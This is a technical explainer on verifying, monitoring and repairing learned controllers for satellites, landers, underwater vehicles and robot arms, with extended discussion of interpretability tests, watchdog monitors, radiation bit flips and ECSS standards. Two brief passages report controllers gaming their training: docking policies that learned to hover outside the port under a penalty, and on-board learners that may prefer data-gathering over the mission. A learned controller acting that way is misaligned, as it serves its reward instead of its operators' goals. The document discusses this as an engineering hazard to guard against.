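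### Does the explanation match the network?

An explanation may look right only because it matches what engineers expected. A deletion test checks the explanation by altering the inputs it ranks highest and comparing the effect with that of altering other inputs chosen at random. But these changes can create combinations of inputs that never occur in service, and the network's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

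Engineers can also apply the same method to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy produces an equally convincing explanation, the explanation can't be describing what the network learned. Another check is to train a network with a known flaw, such as relying only on panel current to detect the Sun, and see whether the method finds it. Engineers should repeat these checks after retraining.

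In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran their method on a trained robot-arm policy and, as a check, on an untrained copy. It found meaningful internal features only in the trained policy.

### Finding features and changing them

The simplest way to look for a feature is with a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations of the CubeSat's controller that a wheel is slow, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to compute commands. To find out, engineers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

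*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent trained to solve box-pushing puzzles. The researchers used probes to locate the agent's internal plans, then altered its activations to make it carry out different ones. In one type of test, this worked 98.8% of the time in the network's third layer, against 27.8% with randomly initialized probes. It was less reliable elsewhere. In the first layer, for example, changing the plan for a box succeeded 56.2% of the time, against 31.5% with random probes.

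Probes find only what engineers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without being given any labels. It is needed because a network may represent more quantities than a layer has units, so that each unit's activation mixes several of them. The autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions uᵢ, each with a strength αᵢ that can't be negative:

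x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions, the strengths and the constant b to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first term penalizes a poor approximation and the second penalizes using too many features. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "Sun near", (0, 1) for "wheel slow" and (0.71, 0.71) for "cable broken". The autoencoder could rebuild the activation (0.71, 0.71) from the first two features at strength 0.71 each, a total of 1.42, or from the third alone at strength 1. The second term favors "cable broken" because its total is lower. That result would be wrong if the Sun was in fact near and a wheel was slow.

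Ahmed and colleagues applied the technique to three policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They listed possible concepts in advance, such as "gripper closing next", and matched features to them using recorded runs. They kept a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time that the feature was active on runs set aside for testing. For the policy OpenVLA, the test runs included new starting positions and a task that was new to the method.

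The researchers then clamped features, holding each at a high value while a simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 features that represented a direction of motion. The share of steps in the feature's direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping random features barely moved the arm.

In another policy, π0.5, clamping the feature for motion in one direction had the opposite effect, cutting the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, and regard the feature's name as correct because the feature does accompany that motion. But an engineer who used the name to correct the arm's movement would have made it worse, and only the clamping test revealed this.

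Some researchers want to use such changes to control robots during operation, and *RoboIRS* (2026) lists several studies that do. On a spacecraft, any such change would make the controller different from the one engineers tested, so they would first have to test the controller with the change applied.

The sparse autoencoder became popular through work on language models, and OpenVLA contains a language model. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, over half a million times the number of connections in InnoCube's controller. Expecting equally clear features in a small satellite controller therefore means extrapolating from a very different kind of network. The puzzle-solving agent is closer to the satellite controller in that it also learned by reinforcement learning, but it moved boxes in a game rather than a machine with inertia.

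Features could also help engineers test a network against its requirements. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* proposes using them to link a network to its written requirements for testing, debugging and formal verification. For the CubeSat, engineers could look for a feature that means "Sun too close" and then search for dangerous situations in which it stays inactive. Each such situation would be a candidate for a closed-loop test.

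### Warnings from activations

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early monitor for networks that classify images. The monitor records which units are on for each correctly classified training image. During operation, it flags a pattern as unfamiliar if it differs from every recorded one in more than a few units. However, the monitor can flag images that the network classifies correctly and miss some that it misclassifies.

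Other monitors are designed to predict whether a network's answer will be wrong. DeChant et al., in *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, trained a second network to predict from the first one's layer outputs whether its answer would be correct. These predictions were right 65% to 85% of the time. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the first network is right. If a network is right 90% of the time, always predicting "correct" would score 90%.

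A controller's monitor also has to warn early enough to act on. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) looked for signs of trouble in OpenVLA's activations during the 15 steps before a simulated failure. Covering part of each camera image with a black rectangle cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. A simple probe then separated steps close to a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

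Despite that result, the probe produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run with a clear image. Some may have been justified, since the policy also failed in 43 of 100 such runs in the main experiment. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They also fitted and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks and starting positions, so they claim only that it can separate the steps in hindsight.

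Ahmed and colleagues did better on new runs. In simulation with π0.5, their monitor detected 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs. Its alarms typically came ten steps after the robot began to fail. That may be soon enough to stop an arm, but it is too late for a lander that has passed its deadline for switching controllers.

The results on a real arm were much weaker. The main monitors were not clearly better than guessing, partly because the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little to detect. One variant detected 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a lid, with one false alarm, but in a cup-stacking task it missed every failure involving the first cup.

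A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still overwhelm an operator if real failures are rare. Suppose one satellite manoeuvre in 1,000 goes wrong, and a monitor has the rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured in simulation. Over 1,000 manoeuvres it would give about 30 false alarms and one correct alarm. An automatic handover at each alarm would interrupt the network about 30 times for every failure it prevented, and each handover carries its own risk.

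### BetterNet in orbit

BetterNet, developed by the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, is a watchdog that relates a network's internal activations to its expected performance. Hobbs and colleagues fitted it for the CubeSat using medium-fidelity simulations. It learned from the controller's activations in each simulated situation and from whether the satellite met its requirements. BetterNet estimates the probability that the satellite will meet both the pointing and the Sun-avoidance requirement. It also computes an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike those in the simulations.

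On flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That would be ample time to switch to another controller, but the published graph doesn't show when the prediction would have crossed an alarm threshold set in advance.

It also shows only one scenario, in which the network correctly gave up the target to avoid the Sun. If the warning had triggered a handover, a backup controller would have replaced a network that was working correctly, and would also have had to give up the target. Engineers could avoid this by having the watchdog predict Sun avoidance and pointing separately.

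A much simpler warning might have worked as well. The target direction was fixed relative to the orbit, so in a 95-minute orbit the Sun can move up to 22 degrees relative to the target in 350 seconds. Since the two requirements conflict once the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target, a warning triggered at 37 degrees could have given the same 350 seconds' notice without using any information from inside the network. BetterNet would be worth using if it predicted failures that such a rule misses, for example when a wheel sticks.

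The outlier score stayed low throughout because the flight resembled the simulations. The scenario therefore didn't test whether BetterNet detects unfamiliar situations, which AFRL says is the purpose of watchdogs.

AFRL reports that a watchdog ran live in shadow mode during the flight, but doesn't name the watchdog. Hobbs and colleagues write that they evaluated the fitted BetterNet model on mission data. Neither account establishes whether the satellite computed the published curve in orbit or the team computed it later from recordings. A curve computed later would show that the flight data contained a warning, but not that the satellite's processor could have produced it in time.

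An earlier trial tested BetterNet on images from the small satellite Slingshot-1, which a network used to estimate an object's position and orientation. According to Aerospace America, BetterNet caught nine out of ten bad estimates. The magazine gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a watchdog that rejected every estimate would catch all the bad ones. One contributor to the article also co-wrote Hobbs and colleagues' paper.

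Engineers would need 299 independent normal manoeuvres without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the watchdog's false-alarm rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of failures, they would need 29 independent failures, all detected. Operators will not wait for 29 failures in orbit, so most would have to come from simulators and hardware tests with deliberate faults. The watchdog's measured rates would then depend on how closely those faults resemble real ones.

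### What should the machine send home?

The ground team can recover every activation and command of a frozen network by replaying its observations on an identical copy, so the machine doesn't have to transmit its activations.

Ten minutes of inputs to InnoCube's network come to about 750,000 bits at 32 bits per number. Sending them would take 25 minutes over the slowest direct link from Mars and almost 42 hours over an acoustic link under ice at five bits per second. The activations of a network with two hidden layers of 256 units would come to about 13 times as much data over the same period.

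The machine should also send the commands it issued and a checksum, a short number computed from the stored network that changes if the network does. If the copy on the ground computes a different command from the same inputs, the fault probably lies in the flight computer, perhaps because radiation altered its memory. If the commands match, the team can look for a weakness in the policy or an error in its inputs. To find an input error, the team needs some raw sensor readings, because a network can respond sensibly to a false position like DART's.

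Cameras make this much harder. One uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits, which would take almost three days to send at five bits per second. Compressing the image can change the activations that the ground copy computes. For camera inputs, a few internal features would be worth sending. A list of 14 concepts, each marked present or absent, is 14 bits long and would take less than three seconds to send.

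Such a summary can leave out the real cause. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short diagnosis from a list of active features and their contributions to the alarm. The diagnoses identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple rule using the same list. The researchers attribute this to the concepts, which covered too few stages of the task. On the real robot, a feature for holding the lid sometimes came on briefly even though the hand had never grasped the lid. A diagnosis could then describe the active features accurately and still give the wrong failure.

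The machine should therefore send the summary first and keep the full inputs on board until ground operators request them, unless it may soon lose contact. It can use the watchdog's warnings to choose which minutes of data to keep, but it should also use simple physical triggers, such as a high rate of rotation, in case the watchdog misses the problem. It also needs to keep some data from normal operation for comparison.

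### Evidence or reassurance?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that transparent monitoring helps operators trust an autonomous spacecraft. The clamping experiments are the best support for treating explanations as evidence, because they tested falsifiable predictions about how a robot would move. In OpenVLA, 12 of 14 predictions held.

The opposing view is that explanations give false confidence. Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models supports this view, and the work on robots adds practical examples. A feature with an accurate name pushed the arm the wrong way, and fluent notes misidentified the type of failure about two times in three. A reviewer who saw only the name or the note would have had no reason to doubt it.

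The results so far justify using explanations to choose tests, but not to run fewer. If attribution shows that the CubeSat's network responds to panel current, engineers should simulate broken cables. If it shows no such response, they still have to run those simulations, because the choice of starting point may have hidden the response. They could also retrain the network without panel current as an input. If the satellite then pointed just as well, they would no longer need an explanation of what the current does.

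## How does the system keep working after damage or surprise?

Engineers can simulate many faults before launch, but some parts will still fail in service. Spacecraft software usually responds in three steps called fault detection, isolation and recovery. It detects that something is wrong, identifies the faulty part, and changes how the spacecraft operates so that it no longer depends on that part.

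### One weak wheel

Suppose one of the CubeSat's reaction wheels wears until it delivers only 60% of the torque the software commands. When the software commands full torque, a healthy wheel changes the satellite's rotation rate by 0.05 degrees per second every second, but the worn wheel changes it by only 0.03. The shortfall therefore grows by 0.02 degrees per second every second. If the alarm threshold is 0.05 degrees per second, to allow for gyroscope noise, the alarm goes off after about two and a half seconds of commanded full torque.

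The software can't identify the faulty part from the shortfall alone, because a gyroscope that reads 40% too low would produce the same shortfall. It can check whether the wheel sped up as commanded. If it did, the gyroscope is more likely to be faulty. But wheel-speed sensors can be wrong too, as InnoCube's were near zero speed.

To recover, the software could switch to a spare wheel, enter safe mode, or turn the satellite more slowly. If it detects the fault too late, these may all fail. For example, the sensor might be 60 degrees from the Sun and moving towards it at one degree per second. A healthy wheel could stop the turn within 10 degrees, but the worn one needs almost 17, so the sensor will cross the 45-degree limit even if the satellite starts braking at once.

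### A controller that hides the damage

A learned controller can train on many faults and compensate for them without identifying them, whereas conventional software needs a prepared response for each fault it can identify. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained a learned controller for a simulated robot that floats on a flat surface and has eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. Thrusters could weaken, stop working or stick open. The robot had to come within 5 centimetres of a goal and stay there for 50 steps.

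During training, a second network called a critic estimated the robot's expected reward, which helped the algorithm judge each action. The critic, unlike the controller, received the true condition of every thruster. With four faulty thrusters, this controller succeeded in 70.2% of runs, compared with 4.8% for a controller trained without faults and 82.4% for one that received the thrusters' true condition. Similar controllers trained on the same faults without the informed critic succeeded in at most 4% of runs, so practice with faults was not enough by itself.

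With one dead thruster, the robot succeeded every time and settled an average of 0.59 millimetres from its goal, compared with 0.55 when every thruster worked. An operator watching only the position error would probably not notice the dead thruster. But the robot can then tolerate fewer further failures, and with four dead thrusters it succeeded only 52.2% of the time. An operator unaware of the damage might schedule a demanding manoeuvre that the robot might not complete if another thruster failed.

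Operators therefore need a fault detector that works separately from the controller. Comparing commanded thrust with measured motion still reveals a dead thruster, because the controller has only changed its commands and the thruster still doesn't work. A thruster stuck open is harder to detect because it fires regardless of the command. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that the software would have to move the robot deliberately to find it, which could mean brief test firings at a quiet time.

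Another trained version estimated each thruster's condition in readable form and passed the estimate to the controller. Its success rate was 11 percentage points lower. An estimator that sent its estimates only to the ground would avoid this loss because it would not affect the controller.

A drop in efficiency can also reveal a fault. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes field trials of a learned controller on a small surface vessel, in which software weakened the right thruster's response. With a 10% or 30% reduction, the vessel still reached its target every time and almost as accurately, but less efficiently. At 50%, the success rate fell to 93%. An operator tracking energy use or travel time would have had a warning before the vessel began to miss its target.

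Reaching the surface may be enough for a badly damaged underwater vehicle. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for this, again without identifying the faulty actuator. It covers three simulated designs, one driven by thrusters, one by rudders and a thruster, and one by fins. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez cite a success rate of 85.7% for the method in real-world tests. Operators can collect a surfaced vehicle in open water, but under an ice shelf the vehicle would rise only as far as the ice.

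### When radiation rewrites the network

A charged particle passing through a memory chip can flip a stored bit. This kind of flip does no permanent damage, and rewriting the correct value repairs it. Until then, if the bit is part of a network's weights, the machine runs a network that differs from the one that was trained and tested.

Suppose a computer stores each weight (the strength of a connection) as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127, and one weight is 20. Flipping its lowest bit changes it to 21, which hardly matters. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes it to 84, and flipping the top bit, which determines the sign, changes it to −108. Flipping one bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight can change it far more, for example from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

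The effect of an error also depends on which weight is damaged. If a weight multiplies an input that is nearly always zero, even a large change to it has little effect. If the next unit outputs zero with or without the error, the error goes no further.

Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated bit flips in six 8-bit networks that estimate quantities. The top bit accounted for 55.5% of the damage from single flips, the next bit for 31.6%, and the other six for 12.8%. The most fragile network predicts when boiling will stop cooling a hot surface properly, a danger in nuclear reactors. Its typical error rose by 5% after 0.063% of its bits had flipped. At Ma and Bloom's illustrative rate for low Earth orbit, one flip per million bits per day, that many flips would accumulate in 1.7 years. The most robust network, which predicts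 the remaining life of jet engines, would take about 64 years to degrade as much.

These figures are medians over many random patterns of damage, so they are a poor guide to the harm a single unlucky flip could do. At the same rate, a network the size of InnoCube's, stored in 8-bit weights, would have a flip about every 11 days and a flip in one of the two most harmful bits of a weight about every 45 days. The tests also didn't include a control loop, in which one bad command changes the next input.

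Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, flipped bits in two networks that sort images into ten classes. As the flips increased, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. The networks' 32-bit numbers were more vulnerable than their 8-bit ones, because the highest bits of the 32-bit numbers are normally unused and a flip there produces an enormous value. When a 1% loss of accuracy was allowed, training with random flips let one network tolerate over 50% more flips and the other three times as many, assuming the hardware protected the 32-bit numbers.

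Ma and Bloom estimate that a tenth of the stored bits would flip every second inside a reactor core, too fast for any repair described here. In a radioactive cell, a robot's electronics more often reach the total dose they can survive, as the cameras on the Fukushima cleaning robot did, and repairing the weights doesn't help once the chip has stopped working.

### Correcting, reloading and limiting

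Error-correcting memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the computer correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. Three or more may go unnoticed. The computer needs to correct each flip before another reaches the same group. InnoCube's network would fill about 1,375 groups at 8 bits per weight. If flips arrive separately at the rate above and the computer corrects them every day, the chance that any group collects two between corrections is about 1.3% over ten years. If it corrects them once a year, about five groups will collect two between corrections over the same period.

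A single particle strike can flip several neighbouring bits, and Ma and Bloom assume that a third of strikes do. Designers can store neighbouring bits in different groups, so that one strike causes several correctable errors instead of one uncorrectable error.

Many small satellites use commercial memory without error correction, but they can keep a master copy of the weights in better-protected memory and reload it regularly. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out that periodic checks use memory bandwidth, and that a damaged network can keep steering between checks. For a small controller, the time between checks can be very short. InnoCube's weights would take up only 11 kilobytes in 8-bit form, so a computer could probably compare their checksum with the correct one before every command.

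Reloading the weights may not restore control immediately. InnoCube's network also uses the previous command and observations, and some controllers keep a longer internal memory. The software must also restore or rebuild these values. Engineers should test a restart in the middle of a turn.

Some designs limit activations so that a damaged weight can't send a huge value through the network. This helps most with floating-point numbers. In Ma and Bloom's 8-bit networks, it removed only 1% to 2% of the extra error on average. A tight limit could also cut off a large command that the machine needs, such as full braking.

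Ma and Bloom's method trains the network so that its weights follow a known mathematical pattern. During operation, the software looks for weights that break the pattern and estimates their correct values from the others. Networks trained this way withstood about twice as many bit flips as unprotected networks before their error rose by 5%, while networks with error-correcting memory withstood 1.62 times as many. For a 50% rise in error, the figures were 1.96 times with Ma and Bloom's method and 1.07 times with error-correcting memory.

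When bit flips were rare, however, error-correcting memory usually did better. The new method requires about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, and it raised the reactor network's error by 11.8% before any bit had flipped. A satellite that can correct its memory every day is therefore probably better off with ordinary error correction.

Engineers can give the most protection to the parts of a network where a bit flip does the most harm. In *CREATE* (2026), errors distorted the internal values of a robot's planning network more than those of its controller, although the errors imitated the effects of low voltage, not radiation. Compressing or retraining a network can change which parts are vulnerable, so engineers should repeat the fault injection after each change. Networks that detect faults need testing too. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) tested a satellite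 fault detector by flipping its bits and by replacing values with zeros or random numbers.

### Three computers and a vote

Another protection is to run the controller on three computers and use the answer that at least two agree on. If each computer fails with probability p = 0.01 and the failures are independent, the group fails when any two or all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

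This is about 34 times better than one computer. Random bit flips nearly meet the independence assumption, because a particle that strikes one computer usually does not affect the others.

Design errors are not independent when every computer runs the same network. Suppose the network itself gives the wrong command in one case out of 1,000, and independent hardware faults account for the rest of each computer's 1% failure rate. Voting among three copies can't correct the network's error, because all three give the same wrong command. The group's failure probability rises to about 0.00124, more than four times the figure above, and better hardware can't bring it below 0.001.

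The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which sets common standards for European space projects, recommends: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." A conventional backup is less likely to share the network's mistakes, but comparing their outputs is harder than comparing those of two identical networks. Identical networks with identical inputs should agree to the last bit, so any difference indicates a hardware fault. A network and a conventional controller will nearly always differ a little, so engineers have to decide how much difference is too much.

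### Inputs unlike the training data

An undamaged network on undamaged hardware can still fail when an input is out of distribution. The simplest check compares each input with its range in the training data. On the CubeSat, this check would miss a broken solar-panel cable in sunlight. Zero current is normal in Earth's shadow, and a strong Sun-sensor signal is normal in sunlight, so only the combination is unusual.

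A better check takes the combination into account. Suppose engineers rescale two inputs, x₁ and x₂, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is ρ, the squared distance of a reading from normal is:

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination of sensor readings is, given how the inputs normally vary together. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance is 2.4 when both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above their means. It rises to 45 when one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, although each reading is equally ordinary by itself. If readings in ordinary operation follow a two-dimensional bell curve, an alarm threshold of 9.2 catches the mismatched pair and flags about 1% of ordinary pairs.

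At one reading a second, that 1% is 864 false alarms a day. Engineers can raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but they will miss more real problems or detect them later. ECSS recommends checking inputs this way and switching to simpler software when the inputs look unfamiliar. It gives no rates for missed or false alarms, so each team has to measure them with both normal and deliberately unusual data.

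A check for unfamiliar inputs can miss false ones and flag ones the controller can handle. DART's false position, 130 metres from its target, would have looked normal for an approaching spacecraft. In the trials with the surface vessel, the controller reached every target even when the position errors in its camera images were over ten times larger than normal, so a strict check would have interrupted it while it was working well.

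Wear can cause two problems. ECSS uses "data drift" for a gradual or sudden change in the inputs, such as darker images from an ageing camera. In "behaviour drift", the inputs may look the same but the right response has changed, for example because an engine has failed. Input checks can catch a darkening camera, in orbit or in a radioactive cell, but they may miss marine growth that slowly weakens an underwater propeller. Engineers can detect that loss by comparing commands with the vehicle's motion.

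A monitor that compares each reading only with recent ones can also miss slow changes, because its baseline shifts along with the fault. Engineers should also keep a fixed reference from the start of the mission.

### Doing less, safely

A machine with a fault can often keep working if its task is made less demanding. The CubeSat with the worn wheel, when rotating at one degree per second, turns almost 17 degrees before it stops. If its software lowers the top speed to 0.77 degrees per second, the satellite can again stop within its original safety margin of 10 degrees, though turns take longer.

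Under ice, a vehicle in a reduced mode usually heads for home. Suppose a vehicle 15 kilometres from open water loses the sensor that measures its speed over the seabed, and its position error then grows by 5% of the distance travelled. It will arrive about 750 metres off course. That hardly matters if it is heading for a long ice edge, but the vehicle could be lost if the only exit is a hole 100 metres wide. The operators have to know before the dive which kind of exit the vehicle will have, because they may be unable to send it that information later.

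In its reduced mode, a robot arm in a glovebox might put down whatever it holds and withdraw while it can still move. Freezing in place would leave the arm exposed to radiation and might block the port. An operator can often help here, so the software could limit the arm's speed and force and hand control to them.

ECSS warns that a machine may pass through other unsafe states on its way to a safe one. While turning its panels to the Sun after a fault, the CubeSat could sweep its sensor across the Sun. Engineers should test each mode change from the awkward positions in which faults may occur, with the fault still present.

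### Changing the network after launch

If a frozen network can't handle a fault, operators can train a new one on the ground or, in principle, let the machine learn on board.

| Approach | What changes | What to retest | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Only the machine and its surroundings | The same network with the worn or damaged machine | Not needed |
| Update from the ground | The whole network | The new network, its flight version and any monitors fitted to the old one | Switch to a stored earlier version |
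| Learning on board | The network, perhaps continually | Every version before it gets control | Restore the last version that passed |

A network with frozen weights can still adapt to faults. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also tested a controller with fixed weights and no memory of earlier steps. With four faulty thrusters, it succeeded in 66.4% of runs, close to the 70.2% achieved by their main controller, which has a memory. When the faults appeared partway through a run, the controller without memory succeeded in 61.0% of runs and the main controller in 64.7%. It therefore makes sense to train controllers before launch for faults that engineers can foresee.

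For other faults, ECSS prefers sending data to the ground and retraining there, where engineers have more computing power and better diagnostic tools. They first need to add the fault to the simulator, or the new network will learn to control the machine as it was before the fault. They then have to repeat the earlier tests, as after any retraining. If they compress the network to fit the flight computer, they must test the compressed version too.

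Uploading a small network is easy enough. InnoCube's network, with 32-bit weights, would take about 12 minutes to send at 500 bits per second, but almost 20 hours at the 5 bits per second of a long acoustic link under ice.

ECSS advises against replacing the old network all at once, because the new one may perform worse or even lock up the system. Operators can first run the new network in shadow mode and compare its commands with the old network's. This catches obvious errors, but the old network still controls where the machine goes, so the test doesn't show how the new one handles the results of its own commands. Operators can next give it control in a small share of cases. On the CubeSat, these could be short turns far from the Sun, during a ground pass.

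The old network should stay on board with its own checksum, and conventional software should control the switch between the old and new networks. As a precaution, the satellite could use the new network for one orbit and then automatically return to the old one unless the ground confirms the change. Operators should check that the old network can still control the satellite, because a network trained only on healthy wheels may be a poor fallback after a wheel has worn out.

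Learning on board would help most where the communication link is slow or absent, and it can adapt the controller to the individual machine. *BERRY* (2023) trains drone controllers to tolerate bit errors caused by low voltage. Training on the drone itself fits the controller to the weaknesses of its particular chip, but the method still starts with a round of training elsewhere.

Radiation can also interfere with learning. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), a low rate of bit flips early in training made almost no difference to the final policy, but performance fell quickly past a certain error rate and stage of training. A mostly trained network that resumes learning after years of service may therefore be more vulnerable to bit flips than one at the start of its training.

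ECSS considers on-board learning unsuitable for most space systems. It requires too much computing, and sending home enough data to check the result can be impractical. A machine may also start choosing actions that produce useful training data over actions that serve the mission. If a broken sensor supplies the data, the network may learn to treat the fault as normal. Engineers on the ground also need an identical copy of the network to replay its decisions after a failure, and their copy would no longer match unless the machine sent every change.

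A more cautious design keeps the network frozen and lets the software adjust only a few numbers within tested limits. For the CubeSat, one such number could be the share of the commanded torque that each wheel delivers, from 50% to 100%. At 60%, the software would divide the network's command by 0.6, up to the wheel's maximum torque. Engineers could test the whole range before launch, and operators could use the number to judge how worn the wheel was.

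## What do existing standards require, and what do they leave out?

ECSS's advice against learning on board comes from a handbook, so a team that ignores it breaks no rule unless its contract makes the advice binding. Contract standards are stricter. They bind a company once it signs a contract that includes them, which is how ECSS standards normally take effect. Aviation law is stricter still, because an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority has certified it.

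Authorities have so far written mostly guidance on AI, and much of it concerns supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The controllers for InnoCube and AFRL's CubeSat were trained with reinforcement learning. The main documents from space, aviation, shipping and nuclear authorities contain no complete method for approving such controllers.

### A handbook and an unfinished standard

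The ECSS handbook, dated 15 November 2024, supplements the general software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C. ECSS (2025) revised that standard on 30 April 2025. The revision's list of main changes includes security and code verification but not machine learning.

In the handbook, ECSS concedes that its existing quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms rather than learning systems. It advises teams to follow the ordinary standards as far as they can and skip activities that are impossible. Code review is one example, because a reviewer can check the few lines of code that multiply and add a network's numbers but can't point to the line that keeps the CubeSat's sensor away from the Sun. ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* finds that the way machine-learning teams train, evaluate and retrain in cycles conflicts with the development process in ECSS standards, and it calls for a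 single process that covers both.

ECSS plans a separate standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, on machine-learning software and how to verify it. ECSS (2025) reproduces a chart from October 2024 that already listed the standard, and a year after that chart still marked it as a new document "in production or planned". Engineers should check its current status before they sign a contract. Without a published standard, a customer who wants binding requirements has to write them, perhaps by adding pass/fail thresholds to the handbook's advice.

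To extend the handbook, ESA is funding a project by KP Labs and Airbus to develop verification methods and try them on three uses of machine learning: finding anomalies in satellite data, navigating by camera and observing Earth. None of these uses has a network commanding a satellite's wheels or thrusters.

### One short section on reinforcement learning

ECSS says the handbook focuses on supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers. The handbook covers reinforcement learning only with a definition and one short section in the chapter on data quality.

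ECSS compares model-based learning, in which the algorithm builds its own model of its surroundings and uses it to plan, with model-free learning, in which it learns directly from the results of its actions. ECSS considers the model-free approach generally simpler and more robust because it has no learned model whose errors could affect it. But a satellite's controller normally trains in a simulator, which is itself a model, and errors in the simulator affect what the controller learns under either approach.

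For advice on checking data against simulation, the section refers readers to another part of the handbook, which mostly covers dividing datasets and defining operating conditions. A separate passage on simulated data is more useful, as it recommends assessing how well a simulator represents reality and calibrating it with measurements where they exist. It also says that high-fidelity simulators generally differ very little from reality, though the difference is hard to quantify. InnoCube's sluggish wheels showed that a team shouldn't rely on that claim without measurements.

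The handbook has no advice on checking whether a reward describes the task correctly. It suggests penalising a network during training as it nears the limits of its safety cage, and says this should improve overall performance. But such a penalty could also teach the network unintended behaviour, as happened with the *SCoCaT* docking policies that learned to hover outside the port.

### Tests designed for sorting images

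The handbook is more practical about supervised learning, recommending separate data for training, choosing between designs and a final test that the team runs only once. A typical split is 80%, 10% and 10% for fewer than 10,000 samples, but 98%, 1% and 1% may be enough for more than a million.

These percentages mean little for a controller. At one command a second, 10,000 samples cover less than three hours of flight, and neighbouring samples are nearly identical, so a test set chosen at random would mostly repeat the training data. Testing on separate flights would be better, but if they all came from one simulator, they would share its errors. The test would not reveal that the real wheels respond late, however the simulated data were divided.

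ECSS also offers a rule of thumb based on the F1 score, which combines two measures of a classifier. Precision P is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall R is the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

ECSS suggests that an F1 score above 0.9 indicates very good performance and that teams should discard an algorithm that scores below 0.8. A lander's hazard detector with a precision and recall of 0.91 would have an F1 score of 0.91, yet it would miss nine of every hundred boulders. ECSS does say that the acceptable score depends heavily on the application, and a lander would need a much higher one. A controller that outputs torques has no F1 score, because its commands aren't simply right or wrong.

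Other tests suit controllers better. ECSS recommends separate tests for the inputs where a mistake would do the most harm, because a good average can hide poor performance on them. For the CubeSat, a team could report results separately for cases in which the Sun lies within 20 degrees of the target. ECSS also recommends adding realistic noise and considering how it grows as sensors age, which matters for a machine that nobody will service.

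The handbook's guidance on testing for radiation is two sentences long. Engineers can flip bits in the network's parameters to see how performance degrades, and can protect the network by voting or combining several models. The handbook doesn't specify how many bits to flip, how many trials to run or how much performance loss to accept. A project can work out the number of bit flips from the radiation in its orbit and the type of memory, but needs its own safety analysis to set the acceptable loss.

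### How serious would a failure be?

ECSS grades software from A (most critical) to D. The grade depends on the worst result a failure could have and on whether there is a compensating provision, meaning something else that could prevent that result.

| Worst result of a failure | Without other protection | With adequate protection |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
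| Major loss of mission performance | C | D |
| Minor | D | D |

Suppose the CubeSat's mission would end if its sensor pointed at the Sun. The network is category B if there is no other protection. An adequate backup lowers the network to category C, but if that backup is software, it is category B. The stricter requirements then apply to the backup's simpler code, which engineers can review, rather than to the network.

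An operator procedure can also count as protection. That might work for a satellite that can wait safely for its next ground pass, but a Mars lander's protection has to be on board.

The handbook excludes category A software, meaning software whose failure could be catastrophic. This rules out fewer uncrewed missions than it may seem, because losing the mission normally counts as critical rather than catastrophic. But in one of the handbook's examples, which is close to the boundary, a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft from camera images, and ECSS classes a collision as catastrophic. Conventional software calculates a range of plausible distances and raises an alarm when the network's estimate falls outside it. Under ECSS's grading, that conventional software would be category A, and the network would stay within the handbook's scope only because the software checks its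 estimates.

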